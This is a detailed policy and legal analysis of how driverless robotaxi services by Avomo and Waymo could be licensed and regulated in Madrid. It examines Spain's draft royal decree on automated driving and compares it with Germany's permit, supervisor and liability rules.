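Spanish transport law treats a service as public transport when a company carries other people for payment. Avomo or Waymo could therefore probably offer free test rides without a transport licence, if the DGT allowed outsiders on board. To charge fares, they would need taxi licences or authorisations for private hire with a driver, known as VTC (*vehículo de transporte con conductor*).

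#### Private hire

The VTC rules suit robotaxis better in one respect, because customers book in advance, usually through an app. But authorisations for trips within a city are hard to get. Under Madrid's transport law, only firms in the region that already held national VTC authorisations when the relevant reform took effect may continue to offer urban trips, according to an impact report by the Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government. The report also covers transfers of authorisations, so a newcomer could presumably buy some or work with a firm that has them. MiraCorredor.tv's *El primer Reglamento regional de Vehículos de Transporte con Conductor (VTC)* put the number of authorisations in the region at about 9,000. Moove Cars already runs private-hire cars in Spain, which gives Avomo an advantage over Waymo here.

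Even with authorisations, a driverless fleet would struggle to comply with the region's VTC regulation. A firm must have at least 75 drivers for every 100 authorisations, according to MiraCorredor.tv's *La Comunidad de Madrid prepara la aprobación del primer Reglamento de VTC*. With 20 robotaxis, Avomo would need 15 drivers. It could meet this rule while specialists sat in the cars, but it would still need 15 drivers after the specialists were gone. The region would have to decide whether remote operators count as drivers.

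The regulation also requires one in every ten vehicles to be accessible to wheelchair users, or two in a fleet of 20. A robotaxi could have an automatic ramp, but someone would have to design a way to secure the wheelchair without a driver.

National rules also forbid VTC cars to circulate in search of customers. Robotaxi companies normally send empty cars towards areas where they expect demand. A taxi association could call this searching for customers, and the company would reply that it isn't, because nobody can hail the cars from the pavement. Ordinary VTC firms face the same prohibition, but their drivers can go home or wait in a car park between bookings, while a company with hundreds of robotaxis would want to keep them moving.

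#### Taxis

A taxi licence would let a robotaxi pick up passengers in the street and wait at taxi ranks. However, Madrid also requires taxi drivers to hold a municipal permit, and the city council's impact report on reforming the taxi ordinance includes an exam for it (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). An automated driving system can't sit this exam, and even if it could, passing would show little about how well it drives.

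The region's taxi rules also limit each holder to 50 licences, according to another impact report by the Comunidad de Madrid. Either of the present test fleets would fit within this limit, but a company that wanted several hundred robotaxis could not run them all as taxis.

#### Who could change these rules

The Sustainable Mobility Law sets an open-ended duty to adapt transport licences, and the Madrid region is also preparing its own mobility law. By September 2025 the regional government had received more than 100 proposals for that law and was about to set up a working group on integrating autonomous vehicles (Comunidad de Madrid, 2025). The regional transport minister said the government was paying special attention to proposals from strategic sectors "such as the taxi".

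The region could remove the 75% rule for driverless fleets or create a separate category of licence. But a regional licence could not replace a national permit to circulate, so Avomo and Waymo depend on both the regional and national governments. If Spain approved its decree in 2027 and Madrid left its transport rules unchanged, a robotaxi could lawfully drive around the capital empty but not carry paying passengers.

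### Streets, stops and access

Each council decides how vehicles may use its streets. Avomo's test zone spans two municipalities and Waymo's initial area spans three, so each company has to follow more than one set of local rules on parking, loading bays and restricted areas.

A council can also keep certain vehicles out of a street. Under Article 37 of the Circulation Regulation, as amended by *Real Decreto 450/2026* (BOE, 2026), the responsible traffic authority may close a road, impose a route, or ban particular vehicles or users from part of a road, but only for reasons of safety, traffic flow or the environment. Anyone who enters such a road without the required authorisation commits a very serious offence.

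Madrid could probably use this power to keep robotaxis away from a school at closing time, or from a street that fire engines use to leave their station. A citywide ban would be much harder to defend. The central State decides which types of vehicle may circulate, and banning an authorised type everywhere would in effect overrule that decision. The council would also need evidence that robotaxis caused danger or congestion on quiet streets as well as busy ones.

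Control of the kerb may matter more in practice. The council could mark pick-up bays to avoid disputes over whether a robotaxi waiting in a loading bay has legally parked. At Las Vegas airport, Waymo collects passengers in zones reserved for autonomous vehicles. Madrid's taxi reform deals with ranks reserved for electric taxis, so the council is already considering dividing kerb space by type of vehicle. But it does not have to do so for robotaxis, and every new bay takes space from residents, deliveries or taxis.

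The city has also drafted its own test scheme, an ordinance on a controlled test environment (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2024). Each authorisation would cover only the test, and the company would still need any municipal licence that the eventual service requires. A successful trial of a pick-up bay, for example, would not entitle Waymo to keep the bay.

### What road owners must provide

Road owners have few duties specific to driverless vehicles. Article 57 of the Traffic Act requires them to keep roads as safe as possible and to install and maintain suitable signs and markings. Clear markings help robotaxis as well as human drivers, but the Act sets no separate standard for cameras. EU rules on road infrastructure call for states to consider whether driver assistance systems can read signs and markings, but these rules apply mainly to motorways and other major roads, so they offer little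 help on a residential street in Hortaleza.

#### Digital data

Royal Decree 450/2026 requires authorities and road owners to supply certain traffic data in digital form through national access points. It sets one deadline for data that already exist and a later one for other data. In large cities that form part of the trans-European transport network, such as Madrid, the main deadlines are:

| Data | Roads covered | Existing data | Other data |
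|---|---|---|---|
| One-way streets | The whole city | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Speed limits | Streets with more than 7,000 vehicles a day | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Loading and unloading rules | The whole city | End of 2026 | No date yet |
| Permanent access restrictions | Streets with more than 7,000 vehicles a day | End of 2026 | No date yet |
| Closures and roadworks | Trans-European network only | End of 2025 or 2026 | No duty to create them |

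The rules for city streets apply only to the city at the centre of each urban area, so they probably do not cover Alcobendas and Getafe. A Waymo car could therefore have official data on one-way streets in Madrid but not in the next town.

The table suggests that a company would learn nothing about roadworks on ordinary city streets. The decree's changes to the Circulation Regulation partly fill this gap, because the duties to report closures and roadworks apply on all types of road. Organisers of races and similar events must also report when they take over a road and when they finish. But the information may be patchy until the DGT publishes the technical requirements for sending it.

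Even complete data could not include a burst water main or a police cordon in the first few minutes. EU approval rules require a driverless vehicle to deal with roadworks and police signals by itself. The data help a company plan routes and might help a car avoid an awkward turn in front of a closed street, but the company can't rely on them to keep the car safe.

Robotaxi companies may also have to supply data. The decree's reporting duty covers passenger transport operators and mobility service providers, and the required data includes obstacles, unprotected crash sites and vehicles travelling in the wrong direction on major roads. A robotaxi fleet's cameras would detect many of these. The decree doesn't explain how actively an operator must look for them, so a company could reasonably ask the DGT before sending cars onto the motorway.

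#### Emergency access

Article 69 of the Circulation Regulation requires drivers to make way when they notice an emergency vehicle approaching, normally by moving to the right or stopping. In the present tests, the specialist can make way if the system doesn't. Road owners don't have to provide special access for emergency crews when robotaxis use their roads.

An empty robotaxi would be a greater concern if it stopped in a narrow street and blocked an ambulance. A remote operator could instruct the system to move the car slowly to a better spot, but if the system had failed completely, somebody would have to come and move it. The authorities can tow a vehicle that seriously obstructs traffic, but towing would be too slow for the patient in the ambulance. A council could ask the company how quickly its recovery crew would arrive, and the DGT could make a maximum arrival time a condition of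 the permit.

### Taxi drivers and the operators

Taxi drivers have two main reasons to object to robotaxis: they could lose their jobs, and they could face competitors with fewer obligations. Hombrados listed the effect on employment among the doubts about the Madrid trials. Invertia's *Madrid y el momento del coche autonomo* (2026), an opinion column, accepted that jobs would be affected in the medium term but argued that the debate should not be only about jobs. It also warned against treating robotaxis as another dispute between taxis, VTC firms and regulators, and said Madrid should ask what it would receive in return for allowing the service.

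The operators can point to the jobs they create. According to WeRide, Avomo manages around 400 autonomous vehicles in Austin and Atlanta with more than 200 specialists. That is roughly one specialist for every two cars, whereas a taxi needs at least one driver, or two if it runs in shifts. The figure leaves out remote operators and engineers at other companies, but on balance it supports the taxi drivers' fear.

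Waymo has better evidence on safety. It compared 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving in five American metropolitan areas, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. It found 841 fewer crashes with injuries, or 82% fewer, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of the about 1,025 that human drivers would have had. For pedestrians, the reduction was 93%.

This is a strong argument for letting Waymo test in Madrid. It is weaker evidence for a service without specialists, because Madrid has different junctions, signs and driving habits. Waymo is starting with manual driving for that reason. The evidence doesn't apply to WeRide, which uses a different system. The DGT will be able to judge both companies from their test reports.

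Waymo also presents its service as a way for blind and older people to travel independently. In Madrid that would depend partly on whether a blind passenger could find the car and whether a wheelchair user could board without help. Taxi drivers already give this help, so a city that cared about accessibility would want to know how a robotaxi company would replace it.

The complaint about unequal obligations is harder for the operators to dismiss. A Madrid taxi driver needs a municipal permit and charges regulated fares. If a robotaxi company could make the same trips without equivalent duties, part of its advantage would come from the rules rather than the technology. The region could give both the same obligations where they make sense, for example on accessible vehicles, or relax the rules for taxis.

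Madrid could not lawfully keep robotaxis out just to protect taxi drivers' incomes. In *Prestige and Limousine* (2023), a case about private-hire cars in Barcelona, the EU's Court of Justice held that the economic viability of taxi services does not justify restricting the number of competitors. The court accepted that traffic management, the use of public space and environmental protection could justify limits. To cap the number of robotaxis, Madrid would therefore need evidence about congestion, such as how many kilometres they drive empty between passengers.

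## Spain's draft royal decree on automated driving

Avomo and Waymo may test their robotaxis in Madrid, but a permanent driverless service needs a royal decree that the Government has not approved. The draft, *Real Decreto XXX/YYY*, would amend the Circulation Regulation and the Vehicle Regulation to allow fully automated vehicles on ordinary roads. The text in circulation is an unofficial 2024 copy that gives 2025 as the year of entry into force but leaves the day and month blank.

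The draft leaves much of the detail to two manuals, one on safe driving and one on certification, so approving the decree would not by itself put a driverless taxi on the road. The Jefatura Central de Tráfico, the DGT's permit body, would have up to two years to publish each manual.

### Status after the November 2026 election

The DGT's list of rules in preparation exists in several undated versions. A long version includes the automated driving decree and adds "and fully automated vehicles" to its title, so there has probably been more than one draft of the decree. That list is old, because it still includes a decree on road signs that the Government approved in June 2025. A shorter version omits the automated driving decree. It probably dates from June 2026, since it no longer includes the decree on intelligent transport systems, approved early that month, but still includes the one on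 vulnerable road users, approved on 23 June.

This doesn't prove that the DGT has abandoned the decree. Another DGT list, apparently from the start of 2026, omits both the decree and an order on three annexes of the Vehicle Regulation. In May 2026 the official gazette published an order updating three annexes of that regulation. If it was the same order, the DGT had kept working on a text that was no longer on its list.

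The general election of 29 November 2026 will probably add to the delay. Under the Government Act (Law 50/1997), an outgoing government may handle only ordinary business until its successor takes office, unless urgency or the general interest justifies more. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that ordinary business excludes decisions that set new policy or constrain the next government. A decree allowing driverless cars would be hard to justify as ordinary business. After the July 2023 election, Spain had a caretaker government for almost four months.

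Unlike an unfinished bill, a draft decree does not lapse when Parliament dissolves, so the new Government can take this one up as it stands. It would still need an opinion from the Council of State (the Government's highest advisory body) and a vote in the Council of Ministers. According to the preamble, the public consultations have taken place, but officials often write a preamble as it should read on the day of approval, so the consultations may not have happened yet.

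Spain may also have to notify the European Commission of the draft. EU law requires member states to notify new technical rules for products and then normally wait three months before adopting them. The draft's preamble mentions no notification. The Court of Justice has held that national courts may not enforce a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify it.

### Article 3 bis: the software as driver

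Article 3 bis would allow fully automated vehicles on the road if their systems are used as the Circulation Regulation requires. While the automated driving system is active, it would count as the driver for certain parts of that regulation, to the extent that their rules suit such a vehicle. A robotaxi's software would then have to give way, keep its distance and pay attention at all times.

The draft lists these parts twice, in Article 3 bis and in the new Annex V, and the lists differ:

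| Part of the Circulation Regulation | Is the ADS the driver? |
|---|---|
| Title I, chapters I–III: general conduct, loads and passengers, control and attention | Yes |
| Title I, chapters IV–V: alcohol and drugs | No |
| Title II: speed, priority, overtaking, stopping, lights | Yes |
| Title III, chapters I, II and VI: doors, seat belts, emergencies | Yes |
| Title III, chapters III–V: driving hours, pedestrians, animals | No |
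| Title IV: road signs and signals | Yes |
| Title V: signs displayed on vehicles | Only in Annex V |
| Title VI: urban traffic | In neither list |

The disagreement over Title V would rarely matter in traffic. Annex V probably prevails, because it gives the section containing its list priority over the general rules. But that section mainly sets out principles for writing a manual, so it is an odd place for a rule on who the driver is.

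Title VI, on traffic in urban areas, matters more to a robotaxi in Madrid. The drafters could not have listed it in 2024 because the Government added it in June 2026 (DGT, 2026). It covers safe routes to school, among other things, according to *España redefine la movilidad con el nuevo Reglamento de Circulación 2026* (2026), an article from the motoring club RACVN. Unless the list is updated, the software would be the driver for the general rules of the road but not for those written specifically for cities. A court could limit the effect of this omission, because Article 3 bis separately requires the ADS to obey the regulation's traffic rules without listing any titles.

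Article 3 bis also applies only to the Circulation Regulation, a weakness that a new list would not fix. Article 17 of that regulation and Article 13 of the Traffic Act both require drivers to be able to control their vehicles. The ADS would be the driver under Article 17, but there would still be no driver under Article 13. The Government could reply that the regulation implements the Act, so the ADS should count as the driver under both. That reading is sensible because the two articles state the same duty, but it makes the meaning of the Act depend on a lower-ranking regulation.

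### Article 18 bis: the system holder

Article 18 bis requires the system holder to "guarantee" compliance with the regulation, Annex V and the implementing rules, because software can't be fined or taken to court. The draft would also define the system holder, which the Traffic Act does not, as the person in whose name the system appears in the Vehicle Register.

This definition would make the holder easy to find, but it would let the companies involved choose the holder. The holder would not need to have developed the software or to control its updates. A carmaker could register a small subsidiary with few assets, or insist that the fleet operator register instead. A family that bought a driverless car might become the holder and have to guarantee the behaviour of software it could not inspect or change. It would be safer to require the holder to show that it can correct the software or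 take the vehicle out of service.

The word "guarantee" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the holder breaches the article whenever the car breaks a rule, even because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. It could also mean only that the holder must take proper care, in which case a company that tested and maintained its system well has done its duty. This could matter in a compensation claim, where a victim might use the article to show that the holder was negligent.

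Article 18 bis would also lift the bans on screens, headphones and phones while the ADS is active. This would mainly benefit someone in the driver's seat of a dual-mode car. A new definition in the Traffic Act would make everyone on board a passenger during automated driving, so the owner could watch a film and could probably travel home drunk. The drafters need to check their cross-references because the Government rewrote the phone rules in June 2026.

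### Duties with no suitable person to perform them

The draft defines remote operators as people who assist the ADS without driving, but it has no rules on their licences, training, working hours or sobriety. The traffic code's chapters on alcohol and driving hours would not fill these gaps, because they apply mainly to drivers. A remote operator could supervise several robotaxis while drunk without clearly breaching the code, although the employer could dismiss them. The DGT's test programme does require remote operators to have held a licence for two years.

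The ADS would also have to check any manoeuvre that the remote operator proposes and refuse it if it would endanger someone. If an operator told the car to pull out around a van as a cyclist approached, the ADS would keep the car where it was. This check makes the car safer, but it weakens the argument that the operator satisfies the Geneva Convention by controlling the vehicle. Spain could still point out that an authorised operator must be able to switch the system off at any time.

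After a crash, the ADS would count as the driver under the chapter on emergencies, and its duties would include giving injured people the most suitable help. The system holder would have to guarantee this help, so it would presumably need to send someone. The draft sets no response time.

Annex V requires a car that breaks down or leaves its ODD to move off the *plataforma* before stopping. The Traffic Act uses that term for the carriageway and its hard shoulders. A car whose motor has failed can't comply, and a robotaxi caught in a sudden downpour on a motorway would have to find an exit or a service area, although stopping on the shoulder might be safer.

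The annex makes an exception if an on-board or remote operator can safely take control and continue the journey. This contradicts the draft's own definitions, under which neither operator drives. It is also hard to reconcile with EU approval rules, which limit assisted movement after such a stop to 6 km/h. The exception works for a dual-mode car with a licensed person on board, and the drafters could restrict it to that case.

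If the ADS shuts down in the middle of a junction, it stops being the driver, because Article 3 bis applies only while the system is active. Nobody else automatically becomes the driver. The holder's general duty continues, so the holder would probably have to arrange for someone to remove the car, but adding a sentence to the draft could make this clear.

The draft also has no rules on continuous remote driving. A company that wanted to deliver empty cars by steering them from a console would still need a test authorisation.

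### From EU certificate to number plate

Suppose the German authorities approve our Madrid robotaxi and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity. Under the draft, the car would then go through these steps:

1. The companies choose a system holder.
2. A technical service chosen by the Jefatura Central de Tráfico checks whether the ADS obeys Spain's traffic rules. The certification manual may let the holder certify this itself.
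3. The holder sends the Jefatura a file on the system.
4. The Jefatura registers the car and issues a circulation permit.
5. The company fits the number plates and can put the car on the road.

The company would still need a transport licence to charge fares. The new Article 14 bis of the Vehicle Regulation would ban any vehicle with an ADS from the road unless it has the permit in step 4.

#### The holder's file

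The file must define the operational design domain (ODD) by road type, specific roads and stretches, light and weather. Under the draft, the company chooses the area. For a service in one district, the file would need a list or digital map of that district's streets.

The holder must also describe tests covering "all possible combinations" of driving conditions and of the objects and events that the car must handle. No company could test them all, because just twenty kinds of object or event, each present or absent, would produce more than a million combinations under a single set of driving conditions. The draft accepts simulation, but a requirement to cover a representative set of scenarios would be more realistic.

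The other contents include details of cybersecurity and access to the event recorder, the approval certificate, and proof that the vehicle's owner has received instructions for using the system. The holder must also show that it has insurance, including for liability if the system fails. Unlike the test programme, the draft sets no minimum amount for this cover. It also doesn't settle who is liable when there is no driver, so the holder could have insurance while it remains unclear whose liability it would cover.

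#### The permit

The draft decree would add three entries to the permit: the system holder's tax number, the operational design domain (ODD) and the functions for remote operation. It would not add a separate entry for the degree of automation, although the Traffic Act has required permits to state it since Law 18/2021. This looks like an oversight, because the holder would have to report the degree of automation before registration.

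The Jefatura "will issue" the permit if the vehicle meets the requirements, which gives the company a stronger position than in the test programme, where the DGT has more discretion. The draft sets no deadline, so the general three-month limit in Spanish administrative law would probably apply. Under the draft, the system holder requests the permit, whereas the vehicle's owner normally applies for registration. If WeRide were the holder and Avomo owned the van, each would depend on the other's paperwork.

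The drafters will also have to update the references to the Vehicle Register. Royal Decree 52/2026 renamed it the National Vehicle Register from 30 January, according to Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Automoción n.º 30* (2026).

#### Updates

The system holder would have 48 hours to report a change in the system's functions, such as enabling it to drive in heavy rain, compared with 15 days for an ordinary change in a vehicle's registered data. The draft doesn't specify whether the 48 hours start when the holder releases the software, installs it or switches on the new function.

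The holder would also have to send new documents to renew the permit. Each vehicle has its own permit, so one update to a fleet of 500 robotaxis could require 500 new ones. The draft doesn't make clear whether the cars may use a new function, such as driving in heavy rain, before the new permits arrive. Since the permit must state the operational design domain (ODD), a careful company would leave the function switched off until then. A single electronic record for the whole fleet would reduce the paperwork without weakening the check.

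#### Level 3 cars

Read literally, the draft could take level 3 cars, which still need a driver, off the road. Article 14 bis applies to every vehicle with an ADS, and the draft's definition of an ADS includes level 3 systems. Annex XIX requires every ADS to have an approval certificate, "in particular" under the EU regulation for fully automated vehicles, but a level 3 system cannot get a certificate under that regulation. The draft also has no transitional rule for level 3 cars already registered. The Government surely doesn't intend this result. Replacing "vehicles with an ADS" with "fully automated vehicles" in Article 14 bis would solve the problem.

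### What the draft leaves to the manuals

The Safe Circulation Manual would set the conditions for driving on public roads, along with any special rules for automated vehicles. Annex V provides the principles. The ADS must, for example:

- put road safety and human life first, then limit property damage, and then help traffic flow
- deal safely with other road users and with traffic police
- recognise its own limits and reach a minimal risk condition without help

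These principles do not settle the difficult choices. A robotaxi behind a slow cyclist can wait and hold up a bus, or overtake with only the minimum legal clearance. The draft ranks safety above traffic flow, but a car that waited at the slightest risk would hardly move. The manual would have to explain how much delay a small gain in safety justifies.

The Certification Manual would set the conditions for self-certification and the tests for compliance with traffic rules. Self-certification would speed up small updates, since the developer knows its software best. It would be harder to defend for a first permit, because the company with the most to gain from approval would be assessing its own system.

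If the decree entered into force on 1 July 2027, the Jefatura would have until 1 July 2029 to publish both manuals. A permit decision could take another three months, so the first ordinary robotaxi might not receive its permit until October 2029. Article 3 bis would allow driverless vehicles during those two years, but Annex XIX makes the permit depend on the Certification Manual. The draft provides no interim procedure, so companies would have to keep operating under test authorisations.

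The draft omits some of the strongest safeguards in the test programme. It does not require crash reports within 24 hours or data on how often people intervene, and it gives the DGT no specific power to suspend a fleet. The EU's approval rules require reports to other authorities, and the Traffic Act contains general powers over permits. Even so, the DGT could find it easier to stop twenty test cars than a thousand cars in ordinary service. The manual could add reporting duties, but the power to suspend a fleet should be in the decree or a higher-ranking law.

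### Whether national certification repeats EU approval

The two checks partly overlap. Annex XIX requires the ADS to perform the driving task alone, stay within its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition, all of which an EU approval authority has already assessed. The annex also requires an "accident prevention system" without defining it. If that means extra equipment, Spain would be adding a technical requirement in a field the EU has harmonised.

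Spain has a better case for checking whether vehicles follow its traffic rules, because German engineers may know little about Spanish police officers' gestures or the new rules for passing a broken-down van. Spain could easily justify a short test that used the EU assessment's results and examined only the differences.

The order of steps in the draft creates a separate legal risk. EU law leaves rules on circulation largely to member states, but it prohibits them from impeding the registration of approved vehicles. Spain would require the file on the ADS before registration and issue the certified car's permit as part of the same process. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the national certificate is an unlawful barrier to registration. Spain could avoid most of this argument by registering the car first and requiring the certificate only for a separate operating permit.

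### What needs an Act of Parliament

A royal decree can regulate certification, the Vehicle Register and the entries on a permit, because Parliament expressly gave the Government those powers. The 48-hour deadline is probably lawful too, because it adds detail to Article 11 bis of the Traffic Act, which already requires the system holder to report changes.

The draft contains no fines to enforce the duty to guarantee compliance, and a decree could not create them. If a robotaxi ran a red light, the council could cite Article 18 bis, but to fine the system holder it would still need an offence in the Act that covered them. The permit would state the car's operational design domain (ODD), so the existing fine for breaching a permit might apply if the car left its authorised district. That fine probably would not apply if the car ran a red light inside the district.

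The draft would also add six definitions to the Traffic Act, including ADS and system holder, as the Government did with other definitions in June 2026. The definition that makes everyone on board a passenger is the most open to challenge, because it could exempt a person in the driver's seat from a driver's duties.

The Safe Circulation Manual raises another question of legal rank. The head of the Jefatura would approve it by resolution, yet Annex V would give its conditions priority over the general rules in the Circulation Regulation, a royal decree, which ranks above a resolution. Under Article 129 of Law 39/2015, a statute may give rule-making powers directly to a body below the Government only as an exception, and it must justify doing so. The Traffic Act gives the certification power to the Government. A court would probably accept a manual that described test methods, but might annul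 one that exempted robotaxis from an ordinary traffic rule.

A taxi association or another affected party could challenge the decree directly in the Supreme Court within two months of publication. It could also object later, when an authority applied the decree in a particular case. If the court annulled the rule on who the driver is but left the registration rules in force, a company would have a valid permit for a car whose driver the law no longer identified.

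The Government could reduce these risks with a short bill that defined the system holder's liability and adapted Article 13. The DGT's June list already includes a bill to amend the Traffic Act, on the exchange of traffic-offence data between EU countries, and the new Government could add these changes to it. An outgoing government can't send bills to Parliament, so the changes have to wait until the new one takes office.

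### The carmakers' case for speed

José López-Tafall, the director general of Anfac, made the industry's case for moving faster when he opened AUCON, Spain's first national congress on autonomous and connected vehicles, in Zaragoza on 24 November 2026, five days before the election. According to Fuentes, the industry considers the technology advanced enough for further steps towards commercial use and says a lack of suitable rules is holding it back while the United States and China pull ahead. Europa Press' *El sector de automoción pide acelerar el desarrollo del vehículo autónomo* (2026) reported the same call for speed.

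Anfac supports its case with a report on the cars already on sale. These cars could offer considerably more automation if manufacturers included all the technology available, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *La automatización de los vehículos avanza por delante de su regulación*. This is a weak argument for this decree, because Article 3 bis expressly excludes cars that only have driver assistance, and the draft doesn't give level 3 owners the exception they need from the duty of attention. If the Government approved the text unchanged, those drivers would gain nothing and might have trouble with their permits.

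The competition argument is also weaker for car factories than for transport services. About 90% of the vehicles built in Spain are exported, according to *Plan España Auto 2030* (2025), the national plan for the car industry. A factory in Spain can build driverless cars for Germany without any change to Spanish traffic rules. A company that wants to develop software in Madrid and then run a service there has more reason to complain, because it can't tell investors when its tests might lead to revenue.

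The Government has encouraged such companies to come to Spain. The plan aims to make Spain a leading European centre for validating new technology and includes a working group on autonomous and connected mobility. Anfac has a role in the working groups and a seat on the executive committee, so it can argue its case there. But validation means testing, which Spain already permits, and the plan's summary gives no date for the decree.

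Anfac's best argument is about certainty, because companies can accept strict conditions more easily than not knowing when the rules will take effect. Parliament authorised the rules in 2021, and the EU has had an approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022. Impulso's *Libro Blanco* (2025), an industry white paper, likewise presents good regulation as a source of competitiveness and public trust, and calls for public authorities, companies, research centres and citizens to cooperate on it.

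### The DGT's caution and the critics

The DGT has promoted testing while moving slowly on permanent use. In its undated presentation *Hacia una movilidad inteligente*, it listed driving licences, insurance, liability and new vehicle codes as subjects for its working groups, and noted that Spain had not ratified the Vienna Convention. The draft decree's preamble also calls for introducing safe automated driving "progressively". These are good reasons not to approve a permanent service based on a few demonstrations. Madrid's two robotaxi projects began only in autumn 2026, so the DGT still has little Spanish evidence about level 4 fleets.

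Experience abroad also supports some caution. Waymo has strong safety results from American cities, but elDiario.es reported that the company had taken its cars off motorways because of an investigation. A regulator needs the power to restrict one type of road without shutting down the whole service, and Spain's draft doesn't clearly grant that power.

Caution explains why the DGT wants more tests before it issues permits, but officials can correct two defects in the draft without more tests. The draft still has two different lists of titles, and remote operators have no alcohol limit.

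Some critics also want faster regulation. El Español's *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi* (2026), an opinion column of 2 December, argues that automation in the taxi sector allows no shortcuts and that the authorities must regulate now. Anfac wants rules so that services can start, whereas people worried about taxis may want rules in place before companies establish themselves through tests. The draft would not satisfy that second group, because it covers vehicles and traffic, not fares, jobs or transport licences. It also largely fails to answer the doubts about accidents, insurance and liability that Hombrados reported in November.

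The choice between speed and caution arises partly from the draft's timetable. DGT officials could start writing both manuals now, using the reports from the Madrid tests, since drafting them doesn't require a decision by the Council of Ministers. If the new Government then published the decree and the manuals together, it could save companies up to two years without removing any safety checks.

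## How Germany and France authorised driverless vehicles

Germany and France both passed rules for driverless vehicles in 2021, while Spain's Parliament only authorised the Government that year to write its own. The German law is more comprehensive than the French one, covering the vehicle, the roads it may use, the people responsible for it and compensation after a crash. But by autumn 2026 no company had used the German law to open a regular robotaxi service.

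The federal government explained in its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, that Germany already allowed tests of driverless vehicles and that it now wanted to start regular operation. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The transport ministry supplied the details in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which took effect on 1 July 2022, two weeks before Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention did.

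### Germany's permits for the car and its streets

Under Germany's ordinance, the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle first applies for an operating permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority. The manufacturer submits an operating manual, safety and cybersecurity concepts and a catalogue of test scenarios, and provides a vehicle free of charge for the KBA to examine. The KBA must approve any later change before anyone uses the modified vehicle.

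The KBA must revoke the permit if it can't rule out a danger to life, and it can suspend the permit while it investigates. Either step takes every car covered by the permit off the road. Spain's draft decree does not specifically give the DGT these powers over a fleet.

The company then marks its operating area on a digital map and asks the authority responsible under state law to approve it. On motorways that the federation manages, a federal company decides instead. The approving authority has to be satisfied that:

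- the car can handle the area by itself
- the roads meet the technical requirements in the operating permit
- the service won't hamper traffic or put people at significantly more risk than ordinary local traffic does
- no other public interest, such as pollution control, stands in the way

The authority must consult the municipality but doesn't need its agreement. One approval can cover all 20 cars if they are identical, and it may ban passengers for an initial period. If the area crosses a state border, both states have to decide.

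Finally, the company registers the cars, which requires both approvals and liability insurance. The registration certificate records the approval of the area. If that approval lapses, the company must take the cars out of service.

In Germany, a vehicle with EU type approval still needs an approved area to operate in, according to a 2022 study by the research network innocam.NRW. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), summarises the study. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a passenger transport permit. The research service thinks the rules on automated vehicles probably cover most of what that permit requires. German transport law has also had a category for shared rides on demand since 2021, whereas Madrid's private-hire rules still include requirements based on the number of drivers.

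### The technical supervisor

The *technical supervisor* is a person who can switch the system off during a journey and authorise manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the street and the only way past is across a solid line, the robotaxi must stop, enter a minimal risk condition and propose a way round. If the supervisor authorises it, the car drives itself past the van. The car must not carry out the manoeuvre, even if authorised, if it would endanger someone.

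Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car to cope without constant monitoring by the supervisor, who is not a driver. One person can therefore look after several cars. If the radio link fails, the car must stop safely by itself. Passengers can also switch the system off, a power that a Bundestag committee added to the bill.

After a stop, the supervisor must find out the cause before letting the car continue. If the cause is a defect, the supervisor must drive the car manually until someone repairs it. A car that endangers traffic must leave the road immediately, and the investigation follows.

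The ordinance requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. More than three penalty points disqualify a candidate. Supervisors may delegate work to assistants with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

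Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance adopted in July 2025. In its reasons for the ordinance, published in the European Commission's database of national technical rules, the German government explained that the 2021 law doesn't cover remote driving because that law was written for systems with no driver. Spain's draft has no equivalent rules.

### Duties of the keeper and the manufacturer

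Most of the continuing duties fall on the *keeper* (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its owner. The keeper must appoint a supervisor or act as one, and provide the rooms and computer systems. Under the Act, the keeper must also arrange for compliance with traffic rules that aren't about driving. Spain's draft is less clear about who performs such duties when a car has no driver.

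Every day before service, the keeper must have each car test-driven and then checked, including its brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. Each car also needs a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. If the daily check took half an hour per car, a fleet of 20 would need ten hours of work each day. The people responsible must be master mechanics or have an equivalent technical qualification and experience.

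The manufacturer must document how the car works, analyse its hazards, protect it against cyberattacks and offer training. It may not sell the car without a valid operating permit. When the KBA checks vehicles already on the market, the manufacturer must give it access to software and algorithms on request.

### Compensation and recorded data in Germany

A pedestrian hit by a German robotaxi doesn't have to identify a driver, because the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault. The only exception is force majeure, which generally doesn't cover a software failure. This liability also covers property damage, so a shopkeeper whose window the car breaks doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, whereas a shopkeeper in Madrid would.

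The Act caps the keeper's no-fault liability. For accidents caused by automated driving, the caps are €10 million for all injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual limits. If a robotaxi hit a crowd and caused €14 million in injury damages, the victims would have to prove fault to recover the last €4 million from the keeper. Spain's compulsory insurance covers up to €70 million for injuries, but only if somebody is liable.

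The supervisor is liable only if a claimant proves fault, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault. The keeper must insure the supervisor as well as the car, as the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote when the bill was before parliament.

The keeper must also store the car's position, speed and software version, the weather, and any manoeuvres the supervisor authorised. The car records these data when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, when it swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. Under the ordinance, only the KBA and the authority that approved the area may use the data, and only to check compliance with the permits.

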